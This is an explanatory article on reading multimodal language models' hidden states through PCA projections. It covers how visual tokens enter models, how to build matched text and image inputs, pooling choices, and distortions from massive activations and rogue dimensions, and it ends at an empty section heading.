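# Interpreting multimodal language models through low-dimensional projections of their hidden states

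## What a multimodal model's hidden states are and what a projection of them shows

A multimodal language model takes text together with images (in some cases also audio or video) and produces text. Between the input and the answer, the model represents everything as long lists of numbers called hidden states. To study how a model handles text and images, researchers often average the hidden states for each input and compress the averages from thousands of dimensions to two or three. They then draw a scatter plot in which each dot stands for one input, with text in one colour and images in another. Dots that fall close together suggest that the model handles those inputs in a similar way. The strength of this evidence depends a good deal on where in the model the hidden states come from.

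### From an image and a question to an answer

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues use the example of a photograph with the question "Are the blinds up or down?" They study LLaVA, a family of openly available models used in much of this research.

The photograph goes to a vision encoder, a neural network that divides it into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. In LLaVA-1.5 the encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. It takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels and returns 576 vectors, one for each patch in a 24-by-24 grid. A connector, usually a small network of one or two layers, then converts each vector to the length the language model uses. These converted vectors are the visual tokens.

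A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one in a table. LLaVA puts the visual tokens before the question tokens and feeds them all to the language model as one sequence.

The number of visual tokens varies between models. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) merges each 2-by-2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token in Qwen3-VL, and larger images produce more tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists settings for the maximum number of visual tokens per image, ranging from 70 to 1,120. A short question about a large image may therefore come to fifteen text tokens and a thousand visual ones, and an average over the whole sequence is then almost entirely an average over visual tokens.

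The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same structure. Each layer first applies attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions in the sequence, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model scores every word in its vocabulary against the vector at the final position and turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable word is the answer, here "up".

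Each position in these models can attend to earlier positions but not later ones. Where the image precedes the question, as in LLaVA, the vectors at the visual positions are therefore the same whatever the user asks. The model combines the picture and the question at the question's positions, so an average over the visual tokens alone leaves out that combined information.

### Hidden states and the running sum

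A hidden state is the vector a model holds for one token after one layer. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 4,096 numbers. A prompt with 576 visual tokens and 24 text tokens has 600 hidden states at every layer. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a software library that many researchers use, describes the output as one set of hidden states for the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) plus one set for each layer. That makes 33 sets here, or about 81 million numbers for one picture and one question. Entry 0 is the input to the first layer, not its output, so a paper that reports results for "layer 16" should specify whether it counts from the embeddings or from the first layer's output.

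A layer does not replace the hidden state but adds to it. Leaving out normalisation steps, Zhang and colleagues write the state of a token after layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is what attention contributes at that layer and f(ℓ) what the feed-forward network contributes. Followed back to the start, the state at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers have added since. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream, and the standard reference is Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

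The addition matters for plots because a token's hidden state retains some of its starting vector at every layer. Text tokens start from a lookup table and visual tokens from a connector, so the two kinds begin in different places. Some of the distance between text dots and image dots at layer 16 may come from this initial difference rather than from any layer in between.

Distances have a definite meaning at the model's output, as *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) explains. The model scores a word by multiplying the last normalised hidden state by that word's vector, number by number, and adding up the results. The log-odds between two answers, such as "yes" and "no", therefore depend only on how far the state lies along the difference between the two words' vectors. Even a large move at right angles to that direction leaves the log-odds unchanged. Distances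 at a middle layer are harder to interpret because many more layers still have to process the state. The usual projection method also picks out the directions in which the data vary most, which may not be the ones that matter for the answer.

Researchers still favour middle layers, and evidence from other methods suggests this is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between chosen groups of positions in four LLaVA models and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They found that general information about the whole image moves into the question's tokens in the lower layers. Information about the particular objects the question concerns moves into those tokens in the middle layers, and the combined result moves to the final position in the higher layers.

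In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer of LLaVA-1.5 to predict a dog's breed from the last token's hidden state. During training, every photograph came with the same question. They then changed the question and measured the probes' accuracy. Up to layer 4, the wording made little difference. At layer 13, replacing the verb "show" with "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40%, although the image and the question's meaning stayed the same. Accuracy recovered in the deeper layers. Yu and Lee assign layers 1–4 to visual grounding, 5–11 to fitting the wording to the picture, 12–15 to reasoning and the rest to formatting the answer.

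The boundaries are based on measurements, but the label "reasoning" is an interpretation that Yu and Lee offer as a hypothesis. It covers a short stretch of layers where the probes better handled a switch from "yes" or "no" answers to "1" or "0". The result with the verb applies directly to projections. A synonym can shift a middle-layer state enough to make a classifier fail, so it can presumably also shift that state's point in a projection. The boundaries also differ between models. By the same test, Qwen2-VL uses fewer layers for grounding and more for reasoning, so layer 14 of one model does not correspond to layer 14 of another.

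### Where the image enters

The models described so far place visual tokens in the sequence alongside the text. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, call this in-context injection and compare it with layer-wise injection, in which the sequence holds only text and image features enter at the model's layers. One layer-wise design adds attention blocks between the ordinary layers so that text positions can attend to the image features. A learned gate, which starts at zero, controls how much image information these blocks add. Another design lets the model's existing attention layers use the image features as well as the text, without giving the image features their own positions in the sequence.

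This difference matters for averaging hidden states, because an in-context model has a hidden state for every visual token at every layer, while a layer-wise model has none. In the in-context model, each layer produces a token's hidden state by adding to the previous one. A layer-wise model instead has image features, which a separate connector computes for each layer, and text positions that have absorbed some of those features. A plot of the image features shows the connectors' output before the language model has processed it. Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same data and measured how similar the visual vectors were from layer to layer. The visual vectors changed smoothly with depth in the in-context model and abruptly in the layer-wise models, while the text vectors changed smoothly in all of them.

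Qwen3-VL is a mixed case. Its visual tokens sit in the sequence, but a scheme called DeepStack also adds features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder to the hidden states at the language model's first three layers. If the average hidden state of the visual tokens shifts sharply within those layers, part of the reason is that new features have been added from the vision encoder.

Models differ in how much they rely on image features that enter at later layers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, supplied different versions of the same photograph at the input and at the later layers, with one object recoloured from red to blue in one version, and asked for the object's colour. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring the object only at the input changed 65–74% of the answers, while recolouring it at the later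 layers changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring at the input changed 5% and recolouring at the later layers changed 63%. Because models with the same design can use it so differently, the architecture alone does not show which vectors carry the visual information that determines an answer.

Some models have no separate vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 multiplies each 48-by-48 patch of raw pixels by a single matrix, adds information about the patch's position, and passes the result to the language model. The module that does this has 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million for the encoder in the larger Gemma 4 models. Visual tokens can be averaged from the language model's input onward, but at the input they are little more than pixels.

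Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, found that the early layers of these models function as an encoder. They gave Gemma 4 the same 797 photographs with no caption, with the right caption and with wrong ones. The text came before the image, so the caption could have affected the visual tokens from the first layer, but it had little effect until layer 12 of 48. After that, the hidden states for different captions diverged quickly. In a second test, they ran text, image and audio separately through the early layers and then joined them. Accuracy on questions that need both the image and the audio stayed near its normal 40.4% if the join came by about layer 12, and fell to 25%, the level of guessing, if it came much later. A plot of this model's visual tokens at layer 8 is therefore in effect a plot of an image encoder's hidden states.

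The same study covers Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from Thinking Machines. The states of its image, audio and question tokens barely depend on one another at almost any depth, yet accuracy drops when the modalities (the kinds of input) join after layer 12. The study found the missing interaction in the boundary tokens, which mark where one kind of input ends and the next begins. Averaging over the image tokens would leave these out, and averaging over the whole sequence would obscure them.

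### The procedure and the questions people bring to it

To make a projection, researchers collect matched pairs, each a text and an image with the same content. They run every input through the model and keep the hidden states from one layer, usually near the middle. Averaging these over the tokens (mean pooling) gives one vector per input. They then fit principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the pooled vectors vary most, and keep the first two or three. Finally, they plot the vectors along those directions and colour the dots by modality, topic or task.

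*Gaze Heads* (2026) contains a good example of such a plot, though it uses the hidden state of a single token where others average over tokens. The researchers took 500 image strips, asked a model about each of six panels in turn, and recorded the hidden state at a colon in the prompt, which gave 3,000 vectors at each of 36 layers. In the two-dimensional PCA plots, the vectors for the six panels overlap before layer 15, form separate groups in order from panel 1 to panel 6 around layers 20 to 28, and merge again after layer 30. On their own, the plots show that the states differ according to the panel in the prompt, which is not very surprising, since the prompts differ too. The plots are more informative because the separation peaks at layer 23, within the range that the researchers had already identified by steering the model, or intervening in its computation.

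People often use these plots to ask whether the model treats text and images alike. If matched texts and images form separate clusters, there is a modality gap, a geometric separation between text and image vectors. A further question is how much of that separation the model's later layers use. People also ask whether the model reasons the same way about both. This is harder to tell from a plot, because reasoning is a process and each dot shows the hidden state at only one point in it. Two inputs may also land close together because they share a topic. Finally, people ask what a region of the plot means, for instance whether the dots in one corner are "the spatial problems". PCA doesn't label regions, and its axes can change when the set of inputs changes.

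### Access to the hidden states

Hidden states cannot be read through a chat window. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and see its outputs without inspecting weights or internal computations, and describes it as the normal condition of third-party evaluations. Commercial interfaces provide at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, and Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those do not provide even that. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, conclude that a closed model is never sufficient for research on internal mechanisms. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is sometimes sufficient, but it is hard to establish from the weights alone whether, for example, a separation between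 text and images comes from the training data.

Most published projections therefore come from LLaVA, Qwen-VL, Gemma and their relatives, which are capable but not the strongest models. Google DeepMind's report reproduces the June 2026 ranking from Arena, where people compare text answers without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Fable 5, a closed model, led with 1508 points. The best open model ranked 15th with 1475, and the largest dense Gemma 4 ranked 43rd with 1451. By the standard Elo formula, Claude Fable 5 would win about 58% of direct comparisons with that Gemma model. Many interpretability studies use models much smaller than that Gemma, such as the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in Yu and Lee's study.

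Chlenski and colleagues tested how well open models can stand in for closed ones. They asked eleven models yes-or-no reading questions and compared the log-odds of the answers, then deleted sentences from the prompts and compared how much each deletion changed those log-odds. Between open and closed models, the median r² (the share of variation in one model's results that the other's account for) was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of the deletions. So two models can agree on an answer but depend on different parts of the text. The tests involved no images, and outsiders cannot make the same comparison with a closed model's hidden states. It is therefore unclear how far a plot from Qwen3-VL or Gemma applies to GPT or Claude.

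## Choosing text and image inputs that carry the same content

A projection displays the largest differences among the hidden states, whatever their cause. If the text items are algebra problems and the image items are street photographs, the plot will probably show two clusters even if the model handles text and images similarly. The same can happen, less obviously, when the two sets share a topic but differ in length, layout or instructions.

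*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives an example from a text-only model. Several teams had trained linear probes to detect whether a model registers that a prompt is a test, usually with training data that contrasted benchmark questions with messages from ordinary users. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, matched the two sets for length, and then rewrote users' messages in benchmark layouts, such as multiple-choice questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, so it had learned the layout. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and layout, made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. It may still have relied on a shortcut, since all its "ordinary use" prompts came from one collection of chats.

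A text and an image can never match in every respect. Researchers can only choose which differences remain.

### Text drawn as an image

The most direct method is rendering. A program draws the words of a problem on a white canvas, so both versions have the same wording. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested seven models on five rendered benchmarks and on two sets of real document images. They compared five input settings:

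- the problem and the instruction as text
- the problem and the instruction together in one image
- the problem as an image and the instruction as text
- the same, with a request to transcribe the image first and then solve the problem in a single response
- two separate passes, in which the model transcribes the image and then receives its own transcription as a new text prompt

The largest losses came on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of them as text and 30.7% as images. Moving the instruction back into text raised the image score only to 39.6%, and transcribing and solving in one response lowered it to 18.0%. Transcribing and solving in separate passes raised it to 94.8%, so the model could evidently read and solve most of the problems it had failed as images. InternVL3.5-8B scored 95.3% on both text and images. On questions about general knowledge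 and graduate-level science, most models lost no more than 8 points.

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the models writing out less of their working. When the input was an image, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were 19 times shorter and Pixtral-12B's were 5 times shorter, often just a number. Among the 4,195 errors the team classified, calculation errors made up 11.1% of those on text and 16.7% of those on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on its own correct text solutions, each paired with the image of the problem, and its accuracy on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so its output must already have contained enough information to solve the problems. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't fully demonstrate causation.

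The difference in working is a serious confound for a projection because it varies together with modality, the property under study. Suppose a model is about to work through the text problems but answer the image problems immediately. Its hidden states at the end of the prompt may then form two clusters for that reason alone, and colouring the dots by modality would hide the cause.

Rendering text as an image also requires choosing a font and resolution. Switching fonts changed accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting lowering it most, and most models did much worse below half the original resolution. The instructions can also differ between versions. In the sample prompts for two of the multiple-choice benchmarks, only the text version asks for "just the letter of the correct answer". Yu and Lee's result with "show" and "feature" suggests that even a smaller wording change can shift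 a middle-layer state.

The text scores need checking too. Pixtral-12B solved 3.8% of the GSM8K problems from the original text and 55.1% from its own transcriptions of the images. Both prompts were text, so something other than modality must have lowered the first score.

Results differed for real documents. On QASPER, which asks questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the paper as text and 77.3% with images of its pages. Sun and colleagues attribute the higher image score to the pages' realistic look, which resembles the models' training data. However, plain renderings of the same text scored 70.5%, so most of the advantage over text remained without it.

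### Separating reading from reasoning

Transcription offers a way to divide up the accuracy gap, the difference in score between text and image versions of the same problems. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, do this in a diagnostic study, whose results led them to develop a training method called TIGER. They measure accuracy on the original text, on the image, and on text that the model has itself extracted from the image in a separate pass. The gap is then the sum of two terms:

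acc(text) − acc(image) = (acc(text) − acc(extracted)) + (acc(extracted) − acc(image))

The first term is the reading loss, which is large if the transcription drops or garbles important content. The second, which Lau and colleagues call a "reasoning-access gap", is the loss that remains when the model works directly from the image. They applied the formula to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rendered in black on white. The figures below are percentages, and the losses are in percentage points.

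| Model | Text | Extracted text | Image | Reading loss | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 | −0.9 | 5.5 |

The reading loss is close to zero or negative, so the second term accounts for almost the whole gap. The gap also appears in larger models. On graduate-level science questions rendered as images, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 dropped from 76.1% to 66.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 82.0% to 77.8%.

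The paper also reports that Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 133 (92%) of the 144 image problems it got wrong in one run. This is weaker evidence of failed reasoning from images than it seems, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and also gets about 122 of the 500 wrong as text. Most of the 133 are probably hard problems in either format. The evidence for a gap between images and text is the 20 or so extra failures on images, which the table shows better.

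The second term is also a remainder, so calling it "reasoning" is an interpretation. A model that transcribes an image when asked to may not extract the same detail while solving the problem. Two passes also give it more computation than one. The formula shows that the model can recover the text, but not that it did so in the run where it failed.

Lau and colleagues found that answers to image problems were not shorter. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 949 tokens on average for text and 985 for images. This seems to conflict with the results of Sun and colleagues, who tested the same model, but the prompts differed. Lau and colleagues included a text instruction to reason step by step in both conditions, while the GSM8K prompts in *Reading, Not Thinking* contain no such request. The benchmarks also differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that giving the same explicit instructions with both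 inputs can remove the difference in how much working the model writes and leave a smaller gap of some 5 to 10 points.

The same team then used a projection to look for the remaining loss inside the model. They ran text problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step, subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and kept the top principal components of the differences. For image problems, they projected the hidden state onto these directions and divided the projection's length by the hidden state's total length. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this ratio rose from 0.315 to 0.377 after TIGER training, which uses problems the model solves as text but misses as images, and accuracy on the rendered problems rose from 70.9% to 82.4%. Because the directions come from contrasting two instructions, they may partly capture the wording of the instructions. Lau and colleagues say the procedure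 doesn't identify reasoning mechanisms causally.

### Photographs, captions and notations

Rendered text tests how a model reads, but it is little help in studying how the model handles pictures of things. For those, the usual pairs are photographs and captions, whose content matches only loosely. A caption may mention a dog and a frisbee, while the photograph also shows the grass, the light and a fence. A separation between the two sets may therefore reflect how much information each contains. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding the model's own detailed caption as a condition between a short text and the image.

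Mismatched captions make a useful control. Harwath and colleagues tested Gemma 4 with wrong captions taken from other photographs in the same collection, so the right and wrong captions had the same style and roughly the same length, and differed mainly in whether they matched the picture. An unrelated sentence from a novel would have differed in style as well.

Single words allow a tighter match than captions. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), a study of vision encoders, pairs photographs of objects with images of the objects' printed names. A photograph and a name might match for a superficial reason, if the encoder has merely learned which letters tend to appear near which objects. The study therefore adds 90 distractors, unrelated words one letter away from the right name, as "beer" is from "bear". It then computes

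Δcos = cos(name, photograph) − cos(distractor, photograph)

where cos is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive value means that the photograph lies closer to the right name than to the lookalike. The same check would suit a projection of a language model's hidden states, though a printed word still has no background, angle or lighting to match the photograph's.

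The benchmark SEAM draws on chess, chemistry, music and graph theory, which each have two established notations for the same object. A chess position can be written as a line of letters and numbers or drawn as a board, and both specify it completely. The text and image therefore carry the same information, unlike a caption and its image. A model may still be more familiar with one notation, having seen far more of it in training.

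### Single concepts swapped for pictures

Another method replaces only some of a sentence's nouns with pictures. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In one question, pictures replace words such as "cards", "aces" and "gas tank". The benchmark has 1,516 questions and 6,946 pictures, or about 4.6 per question. All 42 models were less accurate with pictures, by between 4.2 percentage points (Gemini 3 Flash) and 47.4 (InternVL2-8B), with a mean of 19.6.

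Hua and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to filter their examples with three checks that are worth copying in any study of matched pairs. First, each picture had to fit its place in the sentence. Second, the model had to answer correctly from the full text but wrongly without the words the pictures replaced, which shows that those words mattered. Third, it had to answer correctly when captions replaced the pictures, which shows that the pictures' meaning was recoverable.

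The pictures are still imperfect substitutes. Two people tried to pick the intended concept from four options for each of 213 sampled pictures, and were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. If their mistakes were spread randomly, 30% to 40% of questions would contain at least one picture that a person misidentifies. The true share is probably lower, because the mistakes clustered in specialised subjects and the sentence around a picture helps to identify it. But ambiguous pictures may account for some of the measured gap. Models also scored 4.6 points lower on average with pictures retrieved from a web collection than with generated ones, which tend to show the concept and little else.

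Pictures also make the input much longer. To test whether length explains the accuracy gap, Hua and colleagues restored the original words and added white images of the same size as the pictures. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score in all nine models, so length alone explains very little of the gap. Differences in length could still dominate a plot of hidden states averaged over the whole prompt, even when the answer stays the same.

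The white images were all at the start of the question, so this control doesn't test whether a picture in mid-sentence disrupts the model. A second control tests this by putting an image of the printed word where the picture would go. For seven of the nine models, this lowered the score by 0.4 to 7.0 points, much less than the pictures did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.4% with text, 97.6% with printed words and 92.6% with pictures. The other two models were weaker. One of them, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, fell from 71.0% with text to 31.5% with printed words, and scored only slightly lower with pictures.

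So most of these models lose accuracy because they fail to recognise what a picture stands for, whereas on rendered mathematics they lose it after reading the text correctly. Step-by-step prompting gave mixed results with swapped pictures, widening the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowing it by about as much for the 8B version. Skipping the working, the main suspected cause in *Reading, Not Thinking*, therefore cannot fully explain the gap here.

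The accuracy gap thus depends on how the pairs were made and may not be a single property of a model. Hua and colleagues compared their results with SEAM's for eight models. Accuracy on the two benchmarks correlated strongly (0.81 for text and 0.91 for images), but the gaps did not correlate (−0.03). With only eight models, the true correlation between the gaps could lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. This is therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks measure different things, but it is enough to make a plot from one kind of pair an unreliable guide to another kind.

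### A design for a small study

To test whether a model's middle layers organise scenes by content in the same way for text and images, a researcher can write a small program that generates 100 scenes, 50 with animals and 50 with vehicles, each with one to five objects on the left and some on the right. The program uses each scene's list of objects to draw a picture and write a description, such as "Three dogs are on the left and two cats are on the right." This gives four groups of 50 items: animals as text, animals as images, vehicles as text and vehicles as images.

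Every item ends with the same text: "How many are on the left? Work step by step, then give the number." The scene comes first, as a description or a picture, so that the question's tokens can attend to it. These tokens are identical in all groups, so they are easier to compare than visual tokens, which exist only for images. Each number from one to five should appear as often with animals as with vehicles. Otherwise a cluster of "vehicles" might really be a cluster of fours and fives. The descriptions of animals and vehicles should also have about the same number of tokens.

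Four more conditions use the same scenes and question. In the caption condition, the model describes each picture in a separate pass and then receives its own description in place of the picture. In the other three, the original description follows a blank white picture, a picture from a scene of the other kind, or the scene's own picture. With the text and image conditions, that makes 600 prompts and 100 captioning passes. A single graphics card can run them all in an afternoon with an 8-billion-parameter model.

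| Part of the design | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles in both modalities | Text and images form separate clusters, when in fact the two sets had different subjects |
| One instruction, always as text | The model processes images differently, when in fact the prompts asked for different kinds of answer |
| Caption in place of the picture | The model cannot reason from images, when in fact it misread the picture or the picture contained more detail than the text |
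| Description with a blank picture | The picture's content moved the dots, when in fact the extra visual tokens did |
| Description with another scene's picture, compared with its own | The model connected the picture with the description, when in fact any drawing would have had the same effect |

The first step, before plotting the hidden states, is to measure the model's accuracy on descriptions, captions and pictures. These scores go into Lau and colleagues' formula, with the caption score replacing the score for extracted text. If the formula's first term is large, the captions have lost something the question needs, and the pictures may need to be simpler. The scenes then fall into four groups: solved in both forms, only as text, only as an image, or in neither form. It makes sense to plot the scenes solved in both forms first, because otherwise a difference between text and images could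 come from whether the model answered correctly.

The written answers also need checking. If the model writes three sentences for descriptions and one number for pictures despite the shared instruction, the two sets still differ in more than modality. The program can also draw every picture in a second style, with different colours and layout. If the image dots are as far apart between the two styles as between animals and vehicles, the plot shows drawing style at least as much as content.

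## Averaging hidden states into one vector per input

Mean pooling reduces each prompt's hidden states at a layer to the one vector that a scatter plot needs. For a chosen set S of token positions, the pooled vector at layer ℓ is

m(ℓ) = (1/|S|) Σ hᵢ(ℓ), with the sum running over every position i in S

where hᵢ(ℓ) is the hidden state at position i and |S| is the number of positions. The arithmetic is trivial. What the plot can show depends on the choice of S and ℓ, and on whether a few extreme numbers dominate the sum.

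### Which tokens to average

| Tokens in the average | What the pooled vector can help to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | How whole prompts differ, including their length and make-up | The more numerous kind of token dominates |
| Image tokens | How the model represents the picture | Text-only prompts have no counterpart |
| Question tokens | Whether the same question leads to similar states after a picture and after a description | Early question tokens come before most of the question |
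| Last token | What the model has gathered just before it answers | Depends heavily on how the prompt ends |
| Generated tokens | How the states differ while the model writes its answer | Reflects what the model writes, and how much |

The order of the prompt limits these choices, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. If "How many dogs are there?" comes before a photograph, the hidden states of those words don't depend on the photograph, so a plot of their averages puts every photograph at the same point.

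The same restriction means that an average over a prompt mixes early tokens, which have less context, with late tokens, which have more. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, measured the effect in Qwen3-14B, a text-only model. They gave it 1,024 captions, each with a request to imagine the scene, and checked whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to photographs that an image model also represents as similar. On their alignment score, where 1 is perfect agreement, averages over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410 and averages over the prompt tokens scored 0.184. The average over generated tokens scored higher than any generated token alone, whereas the average over the prompt scored no higher than one token near the end of the prompt.

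This favours generated tokens for studying content, but they are riskier for comparing text with images, because the model may write different amounts for each. On Sun and colleagues' arithmetic problems, averaging would often have meant comparing worked solutions with bare numbers. Taking the same number of tokens from each answer equalises the length but not the content. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B typically began with a generic preamble, repeated the prompt and recalled facts before describing the scene, and that alignment rose as the text reached the content. Two dots may also lie close together only because the model wrote similar sentences, which is easier to check by reading the sentences.

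The evidence for using the last token is mixed. *M3DR* (2025) compared two document-retrieval models built on Gemma 3, and the one that used the last token scored 49.31 on a standard ranking measure, against 35.85 for mean pooling. But retrieval training can teach a model to collect a summary at the last position. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, tested 19 pooling rules on three ordinary text models, using linear probes to recognise 17 properties of passages, such as an academic tone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764. Mean pooling was in the leading group, and its score varied less between models (by under 0.009, against 0.026 for the last token). *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also describes last-token pooling as unstable and model-dependent.

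The best rule also depends on how many tokens carry the property. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that mean pooling dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens. In its tests, the last token worked best for environmental content, while max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension, worked best for social and governance content.

If every prompt in a study ends with the same question, averaging over the question tokens is a sensible main choice, and the last token makes a useful second plot. Each plot needs its own axes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction to last-token states and used it to score every token of a text, keeping the highest score. In every case, this was less accurate than scoring only the last token. Principal components fitted to last-token states may be just as unsuitable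 for plotting averages.

### How the number of tokens moves the average

Take a LLaVA-1.5 prompt with 576 image tokens and 24 text tokens. Its average over all 600 is

m(all) = (576/600) m(image) + (24/600) m(text) = 0.96 m(image) + 0.04 m(text)

Now compare it with a text-only prompt made of the same 24 tokens, and suppose the model processes those tokens identically in both cases. The text-only average is m(text), and the two pooled vectors differ by

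m(all) − m(text) = 0.96 (m(image) − m(text))

The dots therefore lie almost as far apart as an image average and a text average, even though the model processed the question the same way in both cases. Averaging can just as easily hide a real difference. If the picture completely changed how the model processes the question, that change would enter the pooled vector at only 4% of its size.

Image resolution also affects how much text and image tokens each contribute to the average. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.6 typically uses between 576 and 2,304 tokens for an image, depending on the picture. With 2,304 image tokens, 24 text tokens make up about 1% of the average.

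The remedy is to average each kind of token separately, as Wu and colleagues do, and to compare question tokens with question tokens. Giving the image and text averages equal weight removes the effect of the token count, but it is less satisfactory because half of the vector still comes from image tokens, which text-only prompts don't have. If averaging over the whole prompt is unavoidable, adding a blank image to the text-only prompts at least keeps the proportions of image and text tokens the same in both conditions.

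### Outlier tokens and outlier dimensions

Prompt length has a second effect when one token's hidden state is extreme. Suppose the first token's state has norm 1,000 and all the others have norm 10. The first token adds a vector of norm 1,000/24 ≈ 41.7 to the mean of a 24-token prompt, but one of norm 1,000/600 ≈ 1.67 to the mean of a 600-token prompt. If the first state is the same in both prompts, its contributions to the two means differ by 40. The other tokens together add a vector of norm at most 10 to each mean, so the difference in prompt length would dominate the plot.

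Such numbers are realistic. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) followed the token that marks the start of a text through six language models and found that the length of its hidden state jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The jump happens at a fixed layer in each model, usually one of the first few, and the lengths even out again only towards the end. This token is therefore most extreme in the middle layers, which researchers like to plot. These extreme values are known as massive activations.

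Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also prove a bound that matters for plots of individual tokens rather than averages. If M is the squared length of the first token's state and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. In the 600-token example, M is 1,000,000 and R is 599 × 100 = 59,900, so one direction accounts for at least 94% of the total and reflects little besides the start marker.

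A related problem affects single dimensions across many tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined four text models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, and found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" out of 768 dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension had a mean value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Removing a single dimension from that layer left similarities that explained only 2.8% of the variation in the original ones. Rogue dimensions often took distinctive values at the first position or at full stops. Yet setting them to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet.

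Averaging dilutes a single extreme token more as the prompt gets longer, but a dimension with a value near 180 at every token averages near 180 at any prompt length.

In multimodal models, image tokens can also develop massive activations. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 300 photographs each. In ten of the models, an image token developed a massive activation on some or all of the photographs, from 1.7% to 100% depending on the model. This never happened in the other fifteen. The position of the affected token varies from picture to picture. All ten models produced at least one value 5,278 or more times the typical magnitude. In InternVL3.5-8B, one of the ten, an image can take up 256 tokens. If one of them has a value 5,278 times the typical magnitude, the average over the image is still about 21 times the typical magnitude in that dimension.

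These spikes are also unstable. Ngnawé and colleagues applied six common kinds of image damage, such as noise and changed brightness, in 12,000 comparisons. The damage created a spike in 3,152 cases and removed a spike in 476, but the model usually gave the same yes-or-no answer as before. Two nearly identical photographs can therefore have very different image averages, and a plot may show two clusters of images that differ only in whether a spike formed.

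Some image tokens distort the average in a less dramatic way. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that about 40% of the visual tokens entering the language model are nearly the same for every image, and that removing them does not harm performance. If c is the average of these tokens and a the average of the rest, then

m(image) = 0.4c + 0.6a

Comparing two images cancels c and shrinks their difference to 60% of the difference between the informative tokens, but c remains when images are compared with text. The largest group of uninformative tokens lies especially far from the text vectors, so part of the separation between text and image dots may come from tokens that carry no information about the picture. Fan and colleagues identified the groups at the language model's input, and these tokens may account for a different share of the separation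 at a middle layer.

### Removing the effect of outliers

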